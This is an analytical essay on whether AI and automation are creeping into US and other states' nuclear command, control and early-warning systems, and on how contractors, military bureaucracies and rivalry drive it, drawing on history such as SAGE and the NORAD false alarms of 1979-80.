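American early warning seems to meet the definition of creep, at a low level. Separate offices have paid for separate tools, and the tools have moved from combining data towards assessing it. It is unclear whether anyone has decided how much automation to allow in total. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no American guidance or measure for judging proposals to put more AI into NC3, but the workshop was unclassified, so secret guidance may exist. No public evidence shows machine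 learning selecting a nuclear response or sending an order.

### Russia, China and the others

Evidence about other countries is much poorer. Two China specialists told the workshop that the Chinese military was moving towards "intelligent" warfare under an increasingly centralised command. They also warned that there is little public information, and much of what participants said about Chinese motives was conjecture. Some thought that China might want AI in NC3 because it fears for the survival of its forces. Others wondered whether Xi Jinping, having gathered so much power himself, would trust a machine's judgement. Participants noted that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing such systems, but the US assumption is weak evidence that China is doing so.

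Russia's Perimeter system, which dates from the Soviet period, shows that Moscow has been willing to automate part of the process of nuclear retaliation. It does not establish that Russia uses machine learning in NC3 today. Neither the workshop report nor Shanahan's article identifies a specific machine-learning system in Russian or Chinese nuclear command.

Britain and France have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but that promise does not show what software their warning and intelligence staff rely on. Even less information is available about India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Mishra and Reiner describe Israel's use of AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets in Gaza, but those are conventional operations. One can infer at most that Israel has the engineers to do something similar elsewhere. Shanahan adds that in some nuclear-armed states the line between nuclear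 and other military systems is even less clear than in the United States, so outsiders might see automation there without recognising it as nuclear.

### Is AI already inside NC3?

Two well-informed sources from 2025 seem to contradict each other on the use of AI in NC3. The Federation of American Scientists reported that AI was already part of some NC3 systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Three months later, Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision-making procedures.

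Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of "AI". The workshop's summary counts "classic AI", meaning rule-based software, and its main example is software that combines data from several command centres for early warning. By that definition, AI has been in NC3 since the Cold War, so the finding is true but not new. A background paper in the same document defines AI in NC3 as machine learning, as opposed to rule-based systems. Shanahan could have agreed with most of what the summary says about machine learning, which is only that the United States is "likely exploring" it and that US plans for generative AI are unclear.

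The definitions do not fully resolve the conflict, because the background paper also states that American commands have used "narrow AI tools for years" in signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside NC3. "Narrow" means that a tool does one job, and Mishra and Reiner apply the word to both rule-based and machine-learning systems, so the sentence could support either side.

It is harder to decide where NC3 ends. By Shanahan's count, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a "staggering" number of other systems feed into them or could do so. Mishra and Reiner treat Pathfinder as a case of AI in NC3, but someone who regards it as an air-defence tool would call it a neighbouring system. Shanahan thinks AI is "all but certain" to enter neighbouring systems, and he expects it to reach NC3 itself within about a decade. His disagreement with the workshop is therefore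 about what has happened so far and what governments now intend.

Shanahan's claim about intentions is too strong for the United States. In March 2025 STRATCOM told Congress of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". That is a statement of intent, even if "architecture" is vague. Shanahan quotes other lines from the same testimony. He may have meant only that no state plans to give AI a formal part in the launch decision, which would fit the evidence better.

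Northrop's filter is the hardest case for Shanahan. It uses machine learning, so the argument over rule-based software does not apply. It is meant for the satellites that would give first notice of an attack, and his list of command functions includes monitoring the situation. The Space Force had announced its plan to install the filter almost two years before his article. If the filter entered service on schedule, machine learning was already sorting missile tracks for American warning crews when he wrote.

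## Do defence contractors push automation further?

The claim that contractors drive automation creep has three premises:

1. Firms gain from the modernisation of NC3.
2. They influence what the armed forces ask for.
3. NC3 therefore ends up with more automation than its planners would otherwise choose.

Each premise could be true without the next. A firm can profit from a contract it did nothing to bring about, and a firm with a lot of influence might use it to sell a new command aircraft that carries as many officers as the old one.

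### What firms gain

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) that the Pentagon's plans for NC3 and early warning would cost $154 billion over those ten years, with $78 billion for early warning, $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. The total is $37 billion higher than the office's 2023 estimate, partly because the ten-year window now starts and ends two years later. Over the eight years that both estimates cover, the rise is $29 billion. The office's estimate for the same category in *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2014 to 2023* (2013) was $56 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

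Contractors don't receive all of the $154 billion. About $79 billion is for modernisation, and the other $75 billion is for running and maintaining the systems, including military pay. But that total leaves out some command equipment. The Budget Office counts new controls for missile silos and launch centres as part of Sentinel, the planned replacement for today's land-based missiles, and includes only half the cost of new warning satellites in low orbits because they also serve missile defence.

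The growth comes mostly from aircraft and satellites. The Pentagon is replacing the E-4B, the aircraft from which leaders could direct nuclear forces in a war, and the E-6B, which relays orders to submarines. It is also buying new communications satellites and many more satellites to detect and track missiles. None of these is itself an automation programme, but more satellites produce more data, which gives operators a reason to want software to sort it.

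In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara (2026), who oversees nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told Congress that the Air Force manages about three-quarters of the more than 150 NC3 systems and would keep investing in them in 2027. He named Sierra Nevada Corporation as the prime contractor for the E-4C, which will replace the E-4B. The NC3 part of his statement gave no dollar amounts and did not mention AI.

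The AI contracts with known prices are tiny by comparison. The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power, which sells AI forecasts, has a $200 million Air Force contract. Together with the known sums for NORAD's Pathfinder and Northrop Grumman's missile-track filter, that is less than half of one per cent of the $79 billion for modernisation, and some of the money for these contracts probably comes from other budgets.

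Larger contracts may include a good deal more automation than is apparent, since every new satellite needs software on the ground. But the published figures show only that firms gain from modernising NC3, not that most of the profit comes from automation. A small AI company has much more reason to push for automation than a company that builds aircraft.

### Channels of influence

Contractors can influence a purchase by knowing more about it than the buyer does. In the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977), the record of a congressional hearing, Northrop's chairman, Thomas Jones, said that defence budgets often relied on industry's estimates, and that nobody held companies to those estimates unless they had signed a binding contract. Jones had his own reasons for saying this, since he wanted fixed-price contracts and thought Northrop did well under them,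 but it was still a frank admission. The problem may be worse with machine learning, because buyers can find it hard to tell what a product will do before they try it.

Contractors also supply staff. General Dynamics sought an AI engineer for STRATCOM to make command and control less complex, and Lockheed Martin sought one to help bring AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. The New Republic also found that another contractor, DEFCON AI, wanted someone with "deep expertise" in STRATCOM's programmes to help it simulate nuclear planning and decisions.

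These advertisements are decent evidence that contractors' engineers work, or will soon work, close to the officers who decide what STRATCOM needs. An engineer in that position hears about problems early and knows which ones their company could solve. The DEFCON AI advertisement also shows that knowledge of STRATCOM has a market value. Officers who expect to use that knowledge in a later job with a contractor might hesitate to antagonise a future employer.

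But an advertisement does not show who proposed the work. STRATCOM could have decided by itself to use AI and then hired companies to help. The New Republic cites neither a lobbying disclosure that mentions AI for NC3 nor a military requirement that a company drafted, either of which would be much stronger evidence of influence.

Its account of Rhombus comes closer to showing a company seeking influence. Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, advises the firm. In an article for *Foreign Policy*, he wrote that Rhombus had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security establishment had. His praise probably helps the firm gain access to officials, but it does not show that he helped to win the Air Force contract, which is for "strategic decision making" in general and has no stated connection to NC3.

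Rhombus also illustrates why buyers might depend on a seller's account of its product. One of its systems made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. The New Republic suggests that this may not be good enough for starting a nuclear conflict, but the figure means little without knowing what the system was predicting. If a country tests a missile on one day in 100, a program that predicted "no test" every day would be right 99 per cent of the time but useless. Forecasting which of several rare events will happen next is much harder, so 78 per cent might be remarkable for that task.

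### The follow-on imperative

At the same 1977 hearing, James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, presented a theory of how industry could shape military purchases without anyone lobbying in secret. He called it the "follow-on imperative". When a major aerospace production line is about to run out of work, the government gives it another large contract. The new weapon usually resembles the old one but is technically better.

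Kurth contrasted this with the official account, in which the military identifies a strategic need, invites bids and chooses the most cost-effective design. He thought officials saw a big production line as a national resource and did not dare let it close. Only three companies were likely to build large bombers, for example. Ordering a weapon similar to the previous one also caused the least disruption at the factory. Politics added to the pressure, since six of the nine lines he studied were in California, Texas or New York, which have many electoral votes.

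He counted 17 major contracts between 1960 and 1977 and thought his theory could explain 15 of them. Lockheed, for instance, made the Polaris submarine missile, then Poseidon, then Trident. A production line usually started work on a new contract within a year of finishing the old one.

An obvious objection is that the company that built the last missile knows most about building the next one. Kurth replied that in at least three cases, the F-111 fighter-bomber, the C-5A transport aircraft and the Apollo moon programme, the official selection board had preferred a different company on technical grounds and more senior officials had overruled it. He also said that the government should sometimes have asked whether it needed another weapon of the same type.

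Jacques Gansler, a defence consultant who testified alongside him, accepted the pattern but explained it differently. He said a company short of work puts its best people on the next bid and offers a low price, so it may win fairly. Gansler did not think the Pentagon often bought weapons to rescue companies. He thought habit mattered more, because an army that has tanks tends to study another tank.

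Kurth's 15 out of 17 is also weaker evidence than it seems. He included the B-1 bomber as a "delayed" follow-on to the B-70, which never got beyond two prototypes. President Carter had just cancelled production of the B-1, so the manufacturer did not always get the work it needed. A military that simply replaced its weapons as they aged would also produce much the same pattern.

In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) concluded that his theory, the follow-on imperative, had limits. He thought strategic and bureaucratic motives better explained the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Yet in 1977 he had counted two missiles with such warheads, Minuteman III and Poseidon, among the theory's 15 successes. The two judgements are compatible if the theory explains which company gets the next missile contract, and when, but not what is new about the missile.

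Kurth's theory might predict that a company supplying warning software will also get the contract to replace it, but not that the replacement will take over an officer's work. The two could be linked, because a follow-on product has to be better than the old one, and an easy way to make software seem better is to have it do more. This would be worth testing on software, since Kurth studied aircraft, missiles and spacecraft.

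Today's NC3 programmes only partly fit Kurth's theory. As it predicts, the Pentagon is replacing its command aircraft and satellites with new ones of the same kind. But Boeing built the E-4B, and a different company is preparing its successor.

### SAGE

The US Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) in the 1950s to defend North America against Soviet bombers. It is a better historical test because it automated work that people had been doing. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to 24 direction centres. A computer in each centre combined the readings into tracks and calculated courses to guide fighters to the bombers. Operators at more than 100 stations per centre watched the tracks, identified aircraft and assigned weapons. The computers thus helped to direct the response to an attack as well as detect it.

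According to the history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the idea came from George Valley, an MIT physicist on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, and not from a computer company. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, Valley visited a radar station and was appalled by its old equipment and poorly trained operators. He wrote to the board's chairman, and the Air Force soon put him in charge of a committee of eight scientists. The committee concluded that the country needed many radars close together and a central computer that could analyse their data as it arrived. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers to ask about using their machines, they dismissed him as a crackpot.

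He found what he needed at MIT, where engineers were building a fast computer called Whirlwind for a flight simulator. Their sponsor was about to abandon the project. In September 1950 the engineers showed that Whirlwind could receive radar signals over a telephone line and display a passing aircraft.

MIT's role in SAGE looks a lot like a supplier writing its own order. In December 1950, Valley and the Air Force's chief scientist, Louis Ridenour, decided over lunch that MIT should run a laboratory for air defence. Valley drafted a letter asking MIT to do so, Ridenour put it into suitable language, and the Air Force chief of staff signed it that afternoon. MIT's president was reluctant and asked for a study first. The study group, which had 11 MIT scientists among its 28, endorsed Valley's plan, and most of its members later joined the laboratory. In 1955 the laboratory also helped Air Defense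 Command write the 300-page plan that specified SAGE's equipment and staff.

SAGE is therefore good evidence that the people who build a system can influence what the military asks for. But the people in this case were academics at a non-profit laboratory, and they seem to have been motivated more by fear of a Soviet attack than by the desire for a contract.

Commercial firms came in later and did extremely well. The laboratory considered IBM, Remington Rand and Raytheon in 1952 and chose IBM, whose president, Thomas Watson Jr., recalled that he had never worked harder for a sale. By IBM's own account, SAGE brought in 80 per cent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. IBM supplied 56 computers at $30 million each, about a fifth of the whole system's cost of about $8 billion. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that helped write the software, had to hire so many programmers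 that it spun them off into a separate body.

It is less clear whether the Air Force would have chosen this much automation without MIT. Its leaders took Valley's warning seriously, but they also believed that the best defence was a good offence. A later remark by Valley suggests that they needed some persuading. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee 2015), a student thesis on how MIT persuaded commanders to computerise air defence, quotes him as joking that anyone who thought SAGE won acceptance through "its excellence alone" would probably buy the Brooklyn Bridge.

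By the time SAGE was fully working in 1963, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, which it could not stop. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes the system's value by then as questionable, but some sites kept operating until 1982, according to the museum, or January 1984, according to IBM.

In February 1959, before SAGE was finished, the Air Force approved a version with command centres built to withstand nearby nuclear explosions. The Air Defense Command's *Command and Control Planning, 1958-1965* puts its expected cost through 1964 at about $2.47 billion, $272 million more than the unprotected system. The Air Force dropped the plan the following year.

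SAGE's long life is only weak evidence of pressure from contractors. The Soviet Union still had bombers, and the US government cut its bomber defences heavily over the next two decades. IBM had also found other customers, using what it learned from SAGE to build commercial computers and an airline reservation system. The aircraft companies that Kurth studied had no such alternative. General Dynamics and Lockheed both lost heavily on civilian airliners and came to depend even more on the government. Like IBM, large AI companies today have other customers, so they need follow-on military contracts less than specialist defence firms do.

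In the late 1950s the Air Force began work on nearly two dozen computerised command-and-control systems, most of them descended from SAGE, as Volmar (2019) recounts in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*. Volmar looks for an explanation in how large organisations behave, whereas earlier histories stressed a rational response to Soviet bombers. The title refers to a theory that people in organisations who already have a solution look for problems to attach it to. Whirlwind fits this well, since its builders had a computer and were looking for a sponsor when Valley arrived with an air-defence problem.

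### Would planners have chosen less?

Nobody can measure how far contractors have pushed automation beyond what planners wanted without knowing what planners wanted. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no US guidance on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). If none exists, contractors cannot exceed it, but a persuasive company also meets less resistance.

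Contractors also make money from old hardware. Gebara described extensive work to keep the present land-based missiles running, including repairs to their communications and coding equipment. Because Sentinel is late, some of those missiles may stay in service until 2050. A company with a maintenance contract can profit from the delay, and it has no particular reason to want software that would make the equipment it maintains unnecessary. Contractors therefore have a much clearer interest in higher spending than in more automation.

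New military technology firms have the most to gain from selling AI, but workshop participants with government experience said these firms had high valuations but few products, and remained outside the established defence industry. The participants thought this was unlikely to change unless Congress clearly set aside money. Their description is too broad for military AI as a whole, given Rhombus's contract and the work of Palantir and Anduril on Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. It is more plausible for NC3, where much of the equipment is too old to run AI.

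There is better evidence that the demand comes from the military. Northrop's missile-track filter came out of an internal Space Force contest, and the Defense Innovation Unit wrote the September 2026 request for software that would issue alerts within five seconds. Getto (2026) recounts in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that Anthropic refused when the Pentagon wanted it to drop its limits on the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons.

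These cases do not rule out earlier influence by contractors. Officials who ask for an alert within five seconds may have picked that number because a salesperson told them it was possible. But on the public evidence, contractors look more like willing suppliers of automation than the people who first asked for it.

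## Do military bureaucracies push automation or resist it?

Most of the known automation in American warning systems began with a request from the armed forces. But people in the armed forces want different things. A defence secretary may want AI in every command, while the officer on shift in a warning centre would rather keep her screens as they are.

### How enthusiasm could produce creep

Nuclear warning could become heavily automated without anyone in the Pentagon wanting that result. It would be enough for leaders to reward the adoption of new tools, for officers to gain from running new programmes, and for each office to judge only its own programmes.

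Leaders have begun to reward adoption. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) gave every combatant command, with no exception for STRATCOM, 30 days to name at least three AI projects. The Pentagon's chief AI office must rank the projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. It must also measure how much people use each AI system and how much the system helps the mission, and Hegseth wants most future funding decisions to be based on those measures. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI can lose funding.

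These measures are poorly suited to nuclear warning. Nobody can observe how much a tool helps during a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Usage and speed are easy to measure, so an office that has to show progress every month might rely on them.

Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI system might do something its users did not intend. He ordered the creation of a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he calls such hurdles operational risks.

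On paper, the board might be able to waive nuclear safety rules that rest on the Pentagon's own instructions. Hays cites a 2024 instruction on the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that the board has waived a nuclear rule. The memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it has a classified annex.

Officers also have reasons to keep a programme going once it starts. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler (2026) draws on his time as an Army aviation officer. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. Some units found the drones so unhelpful that they left them behind when they deployed, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the pairing. He blames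 a culture that promotes people who report success, and a lack of ways for junior leaders to report problems.

Many offices share responsibility for NC3, so each can easily look only at its own part. Correll described the arrangement to senators in 2025, before he took over STRATCOM, in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. The table combines his answers with details from the senators' questions.

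| Office | Its part in NC3 |
|---|---|
| STRATCOM's commander | Sets requirements and engineering standards for the whole system |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Oversees money and purchasing |
| Air Force, Navy and other services | Buy, run and maintain most of the equipment |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Manages shared infrastructure |
| Space Command | Runs the warning sensors and the system that combines their data |
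| A council of senior officials | Sets priorities and settles competing claims |

Correll said the Pentagon had brought scattered duties together under STRATCOM's commander, who can take a dispute as far as the deputy secretary. Hays thinks too many duties are still divided. Even in Correll's account, the commander sets requirements for systems that others buy, and Correll opposed letting STRATCOM's NC3 centre buy any itself.

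So someone does oversee NC3 as a whole, but it is less clear that anyone tracks how much of the work has been automated. None of Correll's 11 answers about NC3 mentions AI or automation, though the senators did not ask about either.

### From no mention to "accelerate"

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI. By October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, was promising that AI would improve nuclear decision-making, but insisted that it must never make the decisions. His reasons included growing threats and an overwhelming flow of sensor data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). He also called for research into the unexpected behaviour of AI models and their "indirect integration" into nuclear decisions, concerns close to those of critics of automation creep.

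A month later, Cotton gave the example of a president asking how to carry out a plan. Cotton said he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him adding that STRATCOM would never have a machine like the one in *WarGames*, the 1983 film about a computer that nearly starts a nuclear war. He wanted help with planning, intelligence and tracking the state of his forces. But software that helps draft the options also affects the choice, since a president in a hurry is unlikely to pick an option that isn't on the list.

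Air Force officers have gone further. At a conference in early 2025, Major General Ty Neuman, who was in charge of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, said that without AI "we're going to lose". He suggested that AI choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the nuclear forces, because a human operator could not tell which routes an enemy had compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop to check that the data was right. But an operator who cannot tell which routes are compromised may not notice if the AI picks one of them.

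Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, speaking on the same panel, had more modest uses in mind, such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance and spotting trends in cyberattacks. She thought thorough testing and oversight could reduce the risks.

In March 2025, General Anthony J. Cotton told Congress that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (Cotton 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). This is the clearest official commitment, but it takes up only one paragraph, under a heading shared with cybersecurity, in a statement mostly about foreign threats and American missiles, submarines and bombers. Cotton said in the same paragraph that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. The formal requirements that STRATCOM was writing for future NC3 systems would be better evidence of its intentions, but Cotton described them only in general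 terms. STRATCOM had published three sets in the previous year and expected to publish six more.

Correll was still enthusiastic in August 2026, when he said that the first country to make full and responsible use of AI, including in command and control, would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said that AI would not replace people for key decisions, but complained that the United States was still behind where it needed to be in adopting new technology. He wanted tools that "a commander refuses to deploy without". That is a sensible test for most equipment, but in a warning centre it could mean that officers were no longer able to do the job without the tool.

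Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that Correll, STRATCOM's commander, warned in the same speech that enemies could use AI in ways that leave less time for decisions and make escalation more likely, so he sees AI as a danger as well as a remedy.

Correll spoke at the same annual conference on military intelligence technology as Cotton had in October 2024, where audiences expect to hear about AI. But the change since 2018 is real, because Cotton also made the commitment in writing to Congress. The Air Force manages about three-quarters of NC3 systems, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* similarly calls for moving from "deliberate experimentation" to routine use throughout the service.

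### What gets in the way

Senior leaders often get much less than they order. Steckler points out that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Officials involved told him that the programme had no budget of its own and had to use the services' existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and two separate offices managed one of the main purchases.

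Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight kinds: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political, industrial, testing, integration and oversight. Some would affect nuclear systems too. The manager of one Army AI project said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled, which makes it hard to use for training software. Senior officers may be reluctant to give up the equipment and tactics they built their careers on. Steckler argues for modernising testing and oversight rather than cutting them.

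His main example is drones, which need factories, batteries and motors as well as software. He says that tools made only of software are easier to build and spread, and judging by his figures, this can happen fast. According to an official he cites, computer vision raised the number of targets that American staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding a language model raised it to 5,000. Processing targets involves combining and assessing data, the same kind of work that automation creep in NC3 would affect most, so the barriers may be lowest where creep is most likely.

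Resistance to change can even encourage creep. Steckler finds that the military prefers to attach new systems to its existing ways of working, and then stubbornly sticks with them. Hegseth asked for a more radical redesign of whole processes around AI. To redesign nuclear warning that way, officials would at least have to decide how much of it to automate, a decision that a command never has to make if it refuses a redesign but keeps accepting small additions.

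Nuclear staffs have extra reasons for caution. The senators who questioned Correll noted that Global Strike Command came out of a series of embarrassing failures in the Air Force's handling of its nuclear mission. An officer there may have more to lose from a mistake than to gain from a successful experiment. Chris Adams, a Northrop Grumman manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that replacing NC3 equipment was like grabbing the next ring on a playground before letting go of the last one. This avoids gaps in coverage, but automation also creeps in through this kind of piecemeal replacement.

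Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that nuclear uses of AI had a lower priority, which is good evidence against a rush to automate, though caution may not be the only reason. The trade publication Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reports Correll saying that the Pentagon is replacing its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers all at once while it modernises NC3. His staff may be too busy to do more with AI.

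### Caution at the centre, enthusiasm around it

The two sets of evidence are compatible if they concern different parts of nuclear command and control. Shanahan describes the president's decision as the end of a process that depends on many connected systems.

Officers speak cautiously about using AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but they are enthusiastic about using it for the work that leads up to that decision, such as intelligence analysis and planning, and for maintaining and protecting the equipment. Scharre and Depp's list of uses the Pentagon prioritizes over nuclear operations starts with planning and intelligence analysis, and the products of both can reach the people who advise a president during an attack.

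Correll's answers to the senators show how outside systems can enter nuclear warning. He favoured adding data from "non-traditional" sensors to missile warning, and called this an inexpensive way to make warnings more accurate. He may be right, but if a sensor comes with machine-learning software, warning officers will depend on that software even if nobody proposed putting AI into nuclear warning.

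Cautious staff at the centre can limit automation creep only if they can refuse what the rest of the military gives them. NORAD's staff once tried to refuse new computers and failed.

### NORAD's computers and the false alarms

NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado began work in 1966, and the staff started planning better computers almost immediately. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, set out to standardise computers across the military's commands under the Worldwide Military Command and Control System. NORAD concluded that the standard computers would not be good enough for its work, but the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force made NORAD use them anyway.

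*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, described the results. The standard computers were not designed to handle data as it arrived, so programmers had to write complicated extra software. This cost nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of NORAD's software spending. NORAD also had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity, and it tracked most objects in orbit less accurately than planned.

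Poor management added to the trouble. Eight contractors worked under four contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times for the programme's managers to move to Colorado, without success. In 1977 an independent review recommended putting one manager in charge of all the contracts, but the Air Force division responsible for the programme rejected the idea. The system was due in 1976. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979. In 1981 it was still months from completion.

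Two months later, on November 9, data from a test scenario got into the live warning computers. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

The false alarm of June 3, 1980 began with messages that NORAD sent to command posts to check its communication lines. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, usually with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty component began to write other digits in those spaces, so the messages reported a mass attack. The same fault caused another alarm on June 6. A White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that some bomber command crews started their engines.

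Senior officers also held emergency conferences in October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch, and in March 1980, when one of four missiles in a Soviet training exercise seemed to be heading for the United States. GAO thought errors like these two could happen again because no system can allow for every exception, but it considered the November and June alarms preventable.

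A Senate committee suggested in October 1980 that slow purchasing rules had kept NORAD from getting better computers. Jack Brooks, the House committee chairman whose name was on the 1965 law behind those rules, asked GAO to investigate. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused either the delays or the false alarms. It blamed the delays on divided management and the computers imposed on NORAD, and the false alarms on faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages.

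Brooks had an interest in that answer, and GAO acknowledged that it had not had time to study the purchasing process in depth. But how the alarms happened supports GAO's conclusion. A better computer would also have displayed the test data, and it could also have sent the wrong digits if no software checked each message against the data it was based on. The imposed standard might have contributed indirectly, since programmers adapting unsuitable software had less time to write such checks, but GAO did not show that this happened.

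NORAD made several changes:

- It set up a separate $16 million test centre, so that programmers no longer tested software on the live system.
- It added software to trace each message and confirm that it matched the original data.
- It installed a display that showed its own staff what they were sending to other command posts.
- It required its commander to release every outgoing warning message.
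- It stopped using blank attack warnings to test communication lines.

The tracing software added automation, but the commander's new duty put a person in control of a step that the computers had carried out on June 3. Automation in nuclear warning can therefore be reversed, at least after a serious scare. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis.

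The deeper problems lasted much longer. By 1981 NORAD had taken charge of its own computer contracts, but the Joint Chiefs had still not exempted it from the standard. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that five programmes to modernise the system had not put any phase into operation after almost eight years. Two years later, GAO's *Costs to Modernize NORAD's Computer System Significantly Understated* reported that the Pentagon still had not made one person accountable for the whole system.

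This history is good evidence that a department-wide policy can override the objections of a nuclear warning staff. It only weakly supports the idea that bureaucracies automate more than their planners want, because NORAD's staff wanted more capable computers than the standard allowed.

Like the 1970 decision, Hegseth's order applies one policy to commands with very different needs. He wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. But he also requires systems built from parts that users can replace, so removing an unsuitable model should be easier than replacing NORAD's computers was. The memorandum sets out how to waive a rule that slows AI down, but it gives commands no similar procedure for refusing a tool.

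## Does competition between nuclear states push automation further?

American officers who want more AI in NC3 often argue that the United States will otherwise fall behind. Rivalry could push a government towards automation if the other side's weapons left people too little time to react, or looked able to destroy the government's leaders and missiles before it could retaliate. A government might also automate because it thinks a nuclear threat is more believable if a machine will carry it out.

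### Less time to react

Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could all give less warning of an attack, so the steps before and after a leader's decision would have to happen faster.

Soviet engineers concentrated on sending the launch order quickly once leaders had decided. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described the timing in a 1992 interview summarized in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Satellites would detect an American attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviets would not consider it confirmed until radars picked up the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. An order from Moscow reached every launch site in 13 seconds, so leaders could take more than ten minutes to decide and still fire in time.

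Soviet designers also reduced the human role in early warning, but not mainly to save time. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that they planned to let operators evaluate the satellite picture, then dropped the idea. The system now raises the threat level automatically, and an operator who doubts a warning can use a separate channel to argue for blocking it. The chief designers defended this by saying that leading experts had written and tested the algorithm, while operators were less well trained and could be swayed by emotion, an argument they might have made even without an American rival.

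A shortage of time can even lead a government to rely less on speed. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough for a true launch on warning, and that adding satellites helped little. His Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) adds that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could not count on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. In the late 1960s Soviet planners considered launch on warning but chose to ride out an attack instead.

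Under the resulting procedure, the weapons physically cannot carry out a launch order in peacetime. If an attack seems to be under way, leaders send a "preliminary command" that connects the launch system without launching any weapons. The General Staff then waits for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.

Former Soviet officials disagree about how closely they would have followed this plan. Korobushin said the main aim was to launch as soon as the system detected an attack. Russia's published doctrine has also mentioned launch on warning since 2020, though Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same. Even so, the Soviet choice is good evidence that short warning times do not force a government to automate, because the government can arrange to decide later.

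### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

A government can wait before retaliating only if enough of its forces and communications will survive an attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that the states least sure of surviving have the most to gain from automation. Any nuclear state that automates risks a catastrophic accident. A state with a secure second-strike capability gains little by taking that risk, because it could retaliate anyway. A state that expects to lose its command centres in the first minutes of a war might accept the risk to make retaliation more likely. Horowitz and colleagues expect such a state to be more willing to automate early warning, the choice of targets or even launch.

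Insecurity also affects which errors a government fears most. A false alarm is more dangerous than a missed warning for a government that can ride out an attack, but one that can't could be left with nothing to fire if it misses a warning. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack and American officials more about false alarms. They say China is investing in AI to support decisions partly for this reason. This is better evidence of China's motives than of what it has installed.

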